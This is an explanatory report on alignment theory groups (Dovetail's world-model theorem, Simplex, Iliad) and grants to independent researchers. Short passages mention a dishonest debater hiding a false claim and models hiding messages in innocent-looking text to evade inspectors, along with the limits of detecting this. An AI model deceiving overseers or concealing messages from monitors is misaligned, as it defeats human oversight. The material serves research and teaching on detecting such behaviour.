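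A less competent robot gives a blurrier answer. With δ = 0.5, it could step either way when r is 2 or 3, so the observer might first see it step left at 2, 3 or 4. In general, the error in estimating a probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks as the goals get deeper. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no such model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

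They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average and improved with depth at about the predicted rate. This is encouraging, but even this small environment has up to 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and the researchers leave more scalable methods to future work.

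The theorem would have limitations for inspectors who wanted to use it on a capable system. It concerns information in the agent's behaviour and does not prove that the agent uses this information to plan. The relative error can also be very large for unlikely events, so an agent of limited depth may know almost nothing about a rare disaster, which could be what an inspector wants to ask about. The extracted table describes the real environment, so to recover the agent's beliefs, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent already has a model and acts almost optimally according to it.

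The theorem may also have less to do with couriers than it first seems. The goals in the proof have no deadlines, so if every place is reachable from every other, a courier who turns at random will eventually deliver every parcel without a map. The agent must have a model because it succeeds at bets on how often an uncertain event will happen, and couriers don't have to make such bets. Altair and Harwood seem to have had a similar worry, since one of the projects in their 2025 advertisement was to find "a more plausible set of goals" that gives the same result.

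### What Santiago Cifuentes added

Santiago Cifuentes became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025 and began working on the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the theorem's assumptions and needs only much simpler goals.

He first allowed the agent to randomise. An agent that tosses a coin before each bet reveals nothing, yet it does at least half as well as the best possible agent, because one of the two alternatives always succeeds. The proof therefore needs a failure rate below one half. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the two probabilities differ enough, so the observer can look for the point where left becomes more probable than right. The error still shrinks to zero as the bets get longer, but the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that never randomises.

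Cifuentes then let the agent see its surroundings imperfectly, or not at all. Richens and colleagues had said it was unclear what their theorem would become in this case, but surprisingly it still holds. The robot in the corridor needs knowledge only for its first decision. After that step it can wander at random, because it will eventually bump into the door ten times, and each outcome is as likely as if it had walked straight there.

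This also confirms the difficulty with deadlines, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking a long time might make the result false. He also notes that the goals in his result refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal and know nothing about its environment. He leaves open which parts of an environment an observer could recover in that case.

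Cifuentes's simplification of the goals is probably the most useful part. The theorem's formal language treats each possible sequence of outcomes as a separate alternative, so a choice between "at most three openings" and "more than three" in ten pushes involves 1,024 of them. Cifuentes needs only two, because the robot chooses between the door opening several times in a row and its staying shut several times in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, one opening (30%) is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). A perfect robot's choices in these two bets put the door's probability between 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten-push bets gave.

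The error now shrinks roughly as log n / n, much faster than the original bound of 1/√n. The original method's error already shrank as 1/n for a perfect agent, so the improvement is only for imperfect agents, and only for those that do not randomise. Still, an agent that can judge two simple runs of luck is easier to believe in than one that can weigh a thousand alternatives, so this is some progress towards the more plausible goals Dovetail was looking for.

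Cifuentes posted the paper as a preprint on 4 February 2026, a few days after his talk, and credited ARIA for the funding. No journal or conference version seems to have appeared. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that serve as world models for agents, cites it as a preprint.

### From three months to a year

Dovetail produced no papers on its first grant and a theorem on its second, but the longer positions are probably not the reason. Cifuentes needed about three months, the same as the first fellows. He started from a precise theorem with a published proof, and his treatment of randomising agents closely follows the original strategy. The first cohort had mostly been learning the field and looking for questions. A short fellowship may be long enough to extend an existing theorem but not to find a new one. Salaried researchers at a large company produced the original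 theorem, and Dovetail noticed it, listed it as a project and paid somebody to work on it.

Work without such a starting point is a better test of longer support. Cifuentes has said he would like to define a world model more generally, which means settling what the term should cover before anyone can prove much about it. An extra nine months would plausibly help with that. But there seems to be no public list of the fellows who stayed for the year or of what they wrote after their first 10 weeks, so people outside the group can't yet tell what the extra time produced.

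Too much else changed between the two grants to tell from one group whether the extra months helped. Under the second grant, Dovetail had two leaders instead of one, more fellows, the option of full-time work and the experience of earlier cohorts. One strong mathematician among seven fellows could also account for most of the difference. Comparing the fellows who stayed with those who left would not be enough either, because Altair and Harwood decide whom to keep, partly on how well the first weeks went. The fellows they keep would probably look more productive even if the extra months did nothing for them.

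## Simplex, a research group built on computational mechanics

Richens and colleagues showed how an observer could recover a model of the world from an agent's choices. Simplex looks for such a model inside a neural network. Paul Riechers, a physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded the group in 2024 to apply computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with prediction, to AI systems. Within a year it had the backing of a wealthy private foundation, which none of the groups covered so far has had.

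Both founders had spent years in academic research. According to MATS, Riechers earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at the University of California, Davis, then worked for five years as a research fellow in Singapore. Simplex told donors that Riechers had recently turned down a tenure-track post in theoretical physics to work on AI safety. Shai trained rats to perform tasks and recorded their brain activity. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that he thought he had a good intuition for how intelligence works until ChatGPT appeared and made it seem completely wrong.

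### What a predictor has to remember

Computational mechanics grew partly out of chaos theory, which showed that even exact laws of motion allow only limited prediction. It asks what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. A perfect predictor needs to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different probabilities for what could follow.

Riechers and Shai mostly study hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. One of their test cases, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. In the version they first used, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. It then emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the new state. State 1 emits A 85% of the time, and B and C 7.5% of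 the time each. In the same way, state 2 mostly emits B and state 3 mostly emits C.

An ideal observer knows these rules but not the current state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. When a letter x arrives, the belief η (a row of three numbers) changes to

η′ = ηTₓ / sum(ηTₓ).

Tₓ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one. The update applies Bayes' rule once for each letter.

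An observer that starts with a probability of one third for each state and sees an A updates its belief to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, the observer first accounts for a possible change of state, which gives 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. It then multiplies these by the probability that each state emits B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescales, which gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, so state 2 is now the most likely. After two As and a B, the belief would be 0.54, 0.42 and 0.04, and state 1 would still be the most likely.

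Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Mathematicians call this triangle, and its equivalents with more states, a simplex. The beliefs that follow from all possible sequences of Mess3 letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Riechers and Shai call the arrangement of these points belief-state geometry.

Companies train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Riechers told Filan, in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, that according to a result published around 2001, a system that predicts the next token as well as possible every time must also predict the entire future as well as possible. A detail that doesn't affect the next word may matter three words later, and a predictor that had discarded it would then do worse. The result applies directly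 to networks that carry one running memory from step to step. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process earlier text in parallel, so the result was only a hypothesis for them.

### The 2024 experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on Mess3 letters without giving it the hidden states. It had four layers, could read ten letters at a time, and held 64 numbers, called activations, at each position in each layer. After training, they ran every possible sequence through the network and recorded the activations of the last layer. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in the activations that matched the beliefs of an ideal observer, and found the fractal there. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical probability was off by one or two percentage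 points.

A regression with 64 inputs can find a pattern by luck, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the regression on a fifth of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the rest. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also formed gradually during training and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

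The Mess3 fractal is weaker evidence than the result from the researchers' other process. In Mess3 the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief exactly, so a network that stored only its next prediction would produce the same fractal. The other process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer trying to work out its place in the cycle can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances closely, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Distances between next-bit predictions matched them poorly, at 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that it did not yet need, which the researchers could recover only by combining the activations of all the layers.

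The theory requires a perfect predictor to hold this information somewhere, but not necessarily in a form that a linear regression can read. Rick Goldstein, who took part in a hackathon on Simplex's agenda, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly without a linear belief geometry. Ordinary training has produced the readable form in experiments, but it might not do so for every kind of network.

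### From Manifund to Astera

In the summer of 2024, the founders sought funding on Manifund to hire two research scientists and two engineers for one year. They said they had a two-year plan but were held back by being only two people. They planned to test the theory on more realistic data, use artificial processes as benchmarks for other interpretability methods, and develop a science of abilities such as learning from a prompt. The benchmarks would be useful because researchers know what a method should find with an artificial process such as Mess3, but rarely know this for a real network.

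Simplex had by then received seed money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, though the appeal does not give the amount. Shai wrote in a comment that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also committed $30,000 in speculation grants and would announce its main decision at the end of September. That $30,000 would pay one scientist for about two months at the salaries Simplex now advertises.

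By February 2025 the founders were giving their address as the Astera Institute, a private foundation in Emeryville, California, that runs its own research programmes. Simplex's *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from 2026, puts Astera's endowment at more than $3 billion and offers a salary of $140,000 to $200,000 a year, with Astera as the employer. Simplex also has a team in London and another team that works solely on finding where the theory fails. Astera's *AI Safety* describes Simplex as Astera's largest effort to make AI safer through a better scientific understanding of intelligence.

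Neither Astera nor Simplex seems to have published how much Astera spends on Simplex or how many people work there. A paper from February 2026 lists seven authors affiliated with Simplex at Astera. If all seven earned salaries in the advertised range, their pay would total about $1 million to $1.4 million a year, excluding computing and overheads. That is several times the likely total pay of Dovetail's fellows. Simplex's most recent paper also acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, but doesn't give the amounts.

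This arrangement has spared the founders much of the kind of grant-writing that took up Abram Demski's time after he left MIRI. It also makes the group depend on one foundation, which has not said how long its funding will last. Simplex is also part of an Astera programme that includes an attempt to build general intelligence using ideas from neuroscience. Knowledge of how networks represent the world could help the people building such a system as much as the people inspecting it. Astera says that it considers potential harms before it releases code or results.

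### Why this group found a patron

Astera has not explained its choice in detail, but several things probably helped. Riechers told Mahalingam that he and Shai began with "the smallest possible thing we could". A four-layer network trained on three letters takes little compute, and the theory predicted exactly what picture should come out. A donor who knew no computational mechanics could compare the predicted fractal with the measured one and see that they matched. Dovetail's questions allow few quick experiments of this kind. According to Simplex's appeal, the post with the fractal was the most upvoted so far in 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research.

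The founders also needed little start-up time. Riechers had been publishing on the mathematics of prediction since at least 2018, and Shai had studied intelligent behaviour in animals for over a decade. Universities had paid for nearly all of this work, and AI safety funders paid for the shorter period in which they applied what they knew to neural networks, Shai as a PIBBSS affiliate and Riechers as a MATS scholar. Their case is good evidence for PIBBSS's idea of recruiting from other sciences, but we can infer little from it about what a new graduate could do in the same few months.

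Simplex's research also suited its patron, Astera, which funds research on the brain. Riechers and Shai think their theory applies to any system that predicts, including biological ones, and Simplex plans to test it on brain data. This fit may have mattered as much as the experiments, since Timaeus, a comparable group, could also test its mathematics on trained networks but still merged into a larger organisation.

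### How far the theory has got since

The founders acknowledged the theory's weaknesses when they asked for funding. Computational mechanics describes prediction in general, so it could miss whatever depends on the design of a particular network. It is most naturally a theory of optimal prediction, which real systems do not achieve. Like any method of interpreting AI, it also has to work on frontier models. The 2024 paper also did not test whether the network uses its beliefs, and Shai and colleagues expected the beliefs needed for language to have more dimensions than a network has room for.

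In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a transformer's design would constrain belief updating. Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one, but a transformer's attention mechanism adds up contributions from all the earlier letters at once. Under this restriction, the network would start from the belief held before any letters are seen and add a separate correction for each earlier letter. In Mess3, the correction for a letter n steps back shrinks in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the chance of moving to each other state. With x at 0.15, each extra step back reduces the weight to 55% of its previous value.

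The trained network's attention weights followed this rule closely. Halfway through the layer, its activations formed a different fractal, which the formula had also predicted. The second half of the layer then transformed this into the ideal observer's fractal.

The theory also predicted that a network with one attention head, the unit that does this adding up, would fail to reach the predicted solution when x is above one third. The process then usually leaves its state, so an A one step ago is evidence against state 1, while an A two steps ago is evidence for it. The weights would have to alternate between negative and positive, but attention weights cannot be negative. The one-head network did fail. With two heads, one supplied the positive part and the other the negative part, and the network reached the predicted solution.

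Predicting which network will fail is harder than explaining a pattern afterwards, so this is strong evidence for the theory, though only for one family of processes and networks with a single layer. The formula fits best when each state emits its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, but the original experiment used 85%. The researchers did not work out how the second half of the layer does the bending.

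Later work deals with the limited number of dimensions in a network. Five three-state processes running side by side have 243 joint states, so a belief about their joint state varies in 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, five separate beliefs contain the same information in only 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data where each token combined the outputs of all five processes and nothing marked which part came from which process. The activations settled into about 10 dimensions. Larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly.

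The researchers then linked the processes, so that keeping five separate beliefs made predictions somewhat less accurate. The networks still learned the separate beliefs first and used more dimensions only later in training. This also bears on the problem of imperfect prediction, because the theory can describe how the networks fell short of the optimum. However, the researchers built the data from separate parts, and nobody knows how neatly language divides up.

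Simplex (2025) had already reported another way that networks might represent beliefs more compactly. Some sequences need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary model but only one quantum bit in a quantum model. Networks trained on these sequences had the compact quantum geometry in their activations. The networks run on ordinary computers, and "quantum" here refers only to the mathematics of the beliefs.

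The same report described networks trained on tosses of 29 coins with different biases. When such a network is given tosses of a fair coin, its predictions get worse at first, because a few early heads look like evidence for a biased coin. They then recover. The network has to infer which source it is reading as well as what that source will do next, and a language model has to do both whenever it is given an unfamiliar kind of text.

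In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Riechers and Shai, tested this on six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Without training the models on hidden Markov processes, the researchers gave them prompts of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 such processes. They had designed 30 of the processes for the study so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. A linear regression on activations from later in the prompt recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

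The researchers also tested whether the models use these beliefs. They altered the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief, and the models' predictions shifted towards those that belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not bring the predictions closer to that target. This partly fills the gap left in 2024.

The high R² figures overstate the result. When the researchers used sequences in which each letter depended only on the previous one, or on nothing, the regression still fitted surprisingly well in three of the four families of processes. It usually fitted the true sequences better, by roughly the margin the theory predicted, but much of the fit comes from the regression's ability to find structure in thousands of activations. The 9-billion-parameter model typically predicted only as well as an observer who remembers the last three to five letters, though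 its activations seemed to contain more information than its output used. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, and they could not tell whether the part of the belief that goes beyond the next letter affects later predictions.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden process and could calculate the correct beliefs in advance, but nobody knows the process behind ordinary text. Someone who wants to learn whether a model represents itself as being tested therefore has no correct answers to fit a regression to. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the researchers planted a hidden variable with eight states in realistic text and trained a model on that text. They could read a noisy version of an ideal observer's beliefs from the model's activations.

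*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief geometry in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, with no known answer to check against. The search found 13 groups of features that might form a simplex. A point's position in the simplex predicted significantly better than any single feature in three groups for points near a corner, and in four groups for points in the interior. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence and describes the further tests needed to confirm it.

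Simplex's two-year plan from 2024 included training transformers on selected Wikipedia articles to test the theory on natural language. The two years have passed, and the group does not seem to have published such a test. Its 2026 job advertisement still lists finding belief geometry in large language models without supervision as a current project. Extending the theory to natural language, the step that matters most for inspecting real systems, has taken longer than the founders planned, even with a rich patron and about seven researchers.

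## Iliad, from a yearly conference to courses and fellowships

Iliad is a non-profit that trains mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to work on alignment theory. It grew out of ILIAD, a conference first held in Berkeley in August 2024, where Paul Riechers of Simplex led the sessions on computational mechanics. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel directs the organisation, which started in May 2025 and had 15 to 20 full-time staff by August 2026, according to Iliad (2026).

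### The conferences

The first conference opened two months after MIRI announced that its agent foundations team was leaving. The announced speakers included Scott Garrabrant, who had been on that team, and James Crutchfield, the physicist who pioneered computational mechanics. Iliad (2024) offered free tickets, along with help with travel and lodging for people who needed it. Lighthaven, the venue, could house about 60% of the participants in shared rooms.

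ILIAD was an unconference, where participants propose and lead sessions themselves. The organisers also arranged tracks. In addition to Riechers's track, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus led one on singular learning theory, Daniel Hermann led one on agent foundations, and Tom Everitt led one on causal incentives, which uses models of cause and effect to work out what an agent has reason to do. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, led a fifth on how the approaches fit together. The format suits a field without agreed concepts because no committee has to decide beforehand which questions matter, but it leaves little record of what people learned from one another.

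About 120 people came to the first conference in 2024. The second, Odyssey, again drew more than 100, to Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August 2025. A copy of the conference's site on Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* lists both founders of Simplex, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI. According to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), the organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the third conference, Aeneid, from 3 to 7 August 2026, with tickets still free.

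### Proceedings and a journal

The research most directly traceable to the first conference is nine workshop papers. Iliad (2025) explained that academic journals were a poor fit for long-term, abstract work on alignment. Some academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, and some alignment researchers thought academics were slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers wanted a publication that both groups would respect.

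The papers took more than eight months to appear, which the organisers called "silly". They had randomly assigned two other papers to each person who submitted one, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Authors could submit work they had already published elsewhere, so the nine papers are weaker evidence of the conference's influence than they look.

For Odyssey, the organisers tried paying reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to a paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The scheme would cost about $850 a paper, though the organisers had not yet issued the payments when they described it. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference.

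This experiment led to the Alignment Journal, which Iliad is incubating under two managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel. Its advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The journal will favour theory. The editors plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review, and they defend an average of $3,000 a paper by comparing it with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

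The editors hope that funders will use the journal to find the best alignment research. A signed expert assessment would have helped anyone who had to judge Dovetail's first year. But the journal may mostly benefit work that is already mathematical. When a reader asked about speculative philosophy, an editor replied that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective criteria, since "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us". This caution could exclude work that tries to settle the definitions in agent foundations.

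In early 2026 the editors expected no submissions before April. They later began inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal has a board, staff and policies, but is unlikely to have published much.

### From a residency to monthly courses

The six-week programme that Iliad ran with PIBBSS turned out to be a pilot. It took place in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026 and paid residents $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. PIBBSS (2025) listed 35 research directions and marked 20 as more developed. The other 15, which required residents to do more to find a question, included "Embedded Agency and Decision Theory" and "Tiling, Delegation, Reflection", both close to MIRI's old research programme.

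Iliad then split the programme into the Iliad Intensive and the Iliad Fellowship. The Intensive is a taught course, normally four weeks long, for people with a strong mathematical background. The Fellowship is about three months of mentored research, mainly for people who have a doctorate or are working towards one. Intensive participants receive $5,000 for travel and housing, and fellows receive $6,000 a month.

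| Start in 2026 | Intensive | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| April | London, 4 weeks, about 16 people | none |
| June | London, 4 weeks, about 15 people | London, 3 months |
| August | Berkeley, 3 weeks, about 37 people | none |
| September | London, 4 weeks | London, 3 months |
| October | Berkeley, 4 weeks | London or Bay Area, 11 weeks |
| November | London, 4 weeks | London or Bay Area, 14 weeks |
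| December | none announced | London or Bay Area, 14 weeks |

Iliad added the last three fellowships during the summer, citing the number and quality of its applicants. In the summary of its August post, it claimed tenfold growth in applicants "per iteration since April", which can't be right. Iliad had reported 40 applicants for the April course, and three tenfold increases would mean 40,000 for September. The body of the post describes a tenfold rise between April and September, which would mean about 400.

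Even the smaller claim comes from the organiser, and the post gives no counts for the later courses. One form covers all the programmes and takes about ten minutes, so some of the growth may come from the same people applying for several courses. Still, 400 applicants would allow Iliad to be much choosier than in April, when it admitted 16 of 40. One reader had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. Iliad told them this would probably have been enough for the April course.

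### What the Intensive teaches

Participants study one module a day, for about six and a half hours, five days a week. Iliad (2026) released the April materials, which include lecture notes, exercises and solutions by about 20 contributors. The 19 taught modules fall into five clusters: the alignment problem, how neural networks learn, what trained networks represent, agency, and safety guarantees and their limits. Three tracks from the 2024 conference have become modules. One is computational mechanics, in which participants design their own hidden processes and examine the evidence that transformers learn the geometry Simplex predicted.

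One day covers agent foundations, which includes much of what MIRI's researchers worked on, such as the question of how an agent could trust a more advanced version of itself. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it would like to reason that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks this reasoning if both use the same proof system. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Abram Demski's work on tiling agents starts from this difficulty.

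The day also covers logical induction, two decision theories and the thermodynamics of optimisation, so participants get about an hour on each subject, which is enough time to recognise a problem but not to work on it.

The same module introduces coherence arguments. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and can end up holding what it started with and less money. According to the materials, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score. One reader, who had written a post disputing this, was surprised to see it taught. The reader's objection was that an agent may have no preference between some outcomes and can still avoid the losses by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Someone conceded this in reply but added that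 for many real tasks, such as making a profit, the standard of success ranks every outcome. The dispute matters for safety because an agent with gaps in its preferences might be easier to shut down.

The module on debate shows more clearly how theory could produce a safety method. Two AI systems argue about an answer that a human judge couldn't check alone. Suppose one of them claims a result for a calculation of a million steps. It has to state what the calculation looked like halfway through, and its opponent chooses the half that contains the mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half until, after about 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. This works well for formal calculations. For ordinary questions, a dishonest debater may be able to break a false claim into so many parts that nobody, including its opponent, can find the bad one. The module covers this problem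 and the debate-based safety case of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Other modules cover the limits of what inspectors can detect. A model can hide messages in innocent-looking text, but perfect concealment requires a shared secret at least as long as the message. To pass 100 bits this way, two systems would need to share 100 random bits in advance. Schemes that are only too hard to detect in practice avoid this requirement, so the theorem offers limited reassurance.

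Participants in April mostly liked the course and recommended it to others, though Iliad chose which testimonials to print. Iliad also admitted that the teaching was uneven and that not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. The broad syllabus is probably most useful as preparation. If Iliad can teach 30 people at a time most of what newcomers to a group like Dovetail spend their first weeks learning, small groups would not each have to teach it themselves.

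### After the fellowship

The six-week residency was meant to end in a proposal. Iliad would help residents submit these to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, in the hope of another 6 to 24 months of funding. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Iliad Fellowship* (2026) describes the same aim for the autumn fellowship in London. The board's later listing for Berkeley, *Fellowship (Fall 2026)* (2026), mentions only "follow-on funding or research opportunities", but both listings are short machine-written summaries, so the different wording may not reflect a change in aim.

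The residency's organisers called the funding available to academics who move into alignment "vast". That is hard to reconcile with PIBBSS's finances, or with Ryan Kidd's remark that the usual large funders had moved away from agent foundations. A resident who worked on training dynamics, which these funders already support, would have found funding much more easily than one who chose tiling.

Iliad's August 2026 review of its programmes doesn't include the number of residents who won funding. The residents had finished six months earlier, but the first three-month fellowship had only just ended, so most of its fellows could not have had an answer yet. Iliad also offers some fellows extensions, so they would not have to wait for an outside funder. Three months of fellowship and six of follow-on funding would be less than the year or more that Kidd allowed for developing researchers who bridge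 theory and experiment, while a two-year grant would be long enough.

Iliad's other route is to set up research groups itself. In April 2026 it described this as an ambition and gave as models Timaeus and Simplex, which both existed before Iliad the organisation did. A few months later, Iliad said in a job advertisement that it incubates research organisations and has its own research team, and it sought a coordinator to manage relations with the incubated groups. It named none of these groups in the advertisement or its August post. Iliad does appear to have a research team, since it counts researchers among its 15 to 20 staff, but the course materials are the most substantial thing the staff have published about their work so far.

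### Who pays for Iliad

None of these announcements lists a funder or a budget. The coordinator's duties include writing grant applications to "keep Iliad's funding pipeline healthy", so Iliad presumably depends on grants that it has to renew. Philanthropy also funds the journal, which in early 2026 had enough money for its first year.

The allowances give a rough lower limit on spending. The first three Intensives cost about $340,000 in allowances for 68 people, and each fellow costs $18,000 for three months. Salaries must come to much more, since 15 to 20 staff at an assumed $80,000 each would cost $1.2 million to $1.6 million a year.

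Iliad hopes to run courses in both London and the Bay Area every month in 2027, if funding and applications allow. One course of 30 people in each city each month would mean 720 participants a year and $3.6 million in allowances alone. It is hard to see where so many people would go afterwards, since Dovetail and Simplex together seem to have fewer than 20 researchers and few of the 720 could expect a multi-year grant.

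### Short timelines and slow research

Iliad's leaders say they are hurrying because they expect very powerful AI soon. When it announced the three extra cohorts, Iliad (2026) wrote that timelines are short, so "the sooner we can onboard people into the alignment field, the better". Its director of education wrote that AI companies plan to build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years. According to a post under Gietelink Oldenziel's name, superintelligence could plausibly arrive by this Christmas if the companies keep racing.

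The programme runs on a slower schedule. Somebody who took the October course and joined the November fellowship would finish in February 2027. If they then received 6 to 24 months of follow-on funding, starting at once, they would work on their proposed project until between August 2027 and February 2029. The December fellows finish ten weeks after Christmas.

MIRI's leaders held similar views about timing but drew the opposite conclusion and closed their agent foundations team. Iliad's case for theory rests instead on what its course materials describe as the central challenge, reasoning about superintelligent agents before they exist and before anyone can learn from mistakes. That challenge would make theory valuable, but it is no reason to think theory will be ready in time.

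The position makes more sense if Iliad's leaders are uncertain. A plausible outcome isn't necessarily likely, and the prediction about Christmas depends on continued racing. If AI takes ten years, or governments slow it down, people trained in 2026 will have had time to become useful, but they won't be ready unless someone trains them now. Training them is reasonable even for someone who thinks the slower future is less likely.

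Iliad may also expect theoretical research to speed up. It has advertised for a chief technology officer to run its "research automation infrastructure". If AI systems could soon do much of the mathematics, the field would be short of people who can judge which theorems are worth proving and whether a proof is relevant to safety. Four weeks of broad teaching would be better preparation for that role than for proving a new theorem unaided. However, Iliad has not made this argument in its announcements, and judging which theorems matter may take the longest to learn.

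Iliad's staff acknowledge that working in a hurry has caused problems. Almost none of the April course's modules were written more than two days before they were taught. The director of education calls Iliad "a chaotic place" where priorities and job descriptions change rapidly. The summer fellows learned exactly what they had to produce only after their three months had begun.

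## Independent researchers paid by small grants

Some theorists work outside any institute, alone or in very small groups, choosing their own problems and living on grants. John Wentworth, who led a track at Iliad's first conference, has worked this way since about 2019. Vanessa Kosoy has too, for much of that time, though she now leads a small group on learning-theoretic AI safety. The clearest public record of such researchers' funding comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supported both of them in 2025.

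### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF calls its method the S-Process ("Simulation Process"). Each evaluator draws a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curves normally fall, because the first $50,000 may keep a researcher at work while the fifth $50,000 adds little. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values giving each of them another dollar to allocate. The participants then take turns, each giving to whichever applicant still has the highest value on their own curves (Mowshowitz 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

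Suppose a donor has $200,000 to give in blocks of $50,000, and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, score a theorist and a policy group like this:

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the theorist | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana on the policy group | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben on the theorist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the policy group | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The donor values successive blocks of money given through Ana at 10, 8 and 5, and through Ben at 9, 6 and 4, so the two allocate blocks in the order Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben. Ana gives her first block to the theorist, and Ben gives his to the policy group. Because Ben has already funded the policy group's first block, Ana now chooses between a second block for the theorist, which she values at 6, and a second block for the policy group, which she values at 4. She chooses the theorist again, and Ben gives his second block to the policy group. Each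 applicant ends up with two blocks, or $100,000, although Ben thinks the theorist's work is almost worthless.

If the donor had averaged the two sets of scores, the policy group would have received $150,000 and the theorist $50,000. One enthusiastic evaluator has therefore doubled the theorist's money, which helps in a field where few people can judge the work. Evaluators can also manipulate the results, for instance by understating an applicant's value in the hope that somebody else will pay. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who did this would be easy to spot.

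In 2025 SFF added a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves averaged those of all twelve real evaluators. Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

### The awards of 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made seven awards to theorists outside large organisations. The table's last column shows any advance that SFF awarded as a speculation grant.

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average evaluator | Total | Advance |
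|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 | $20,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 | $200,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 | $210,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 | $20,000 |
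| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 | none |

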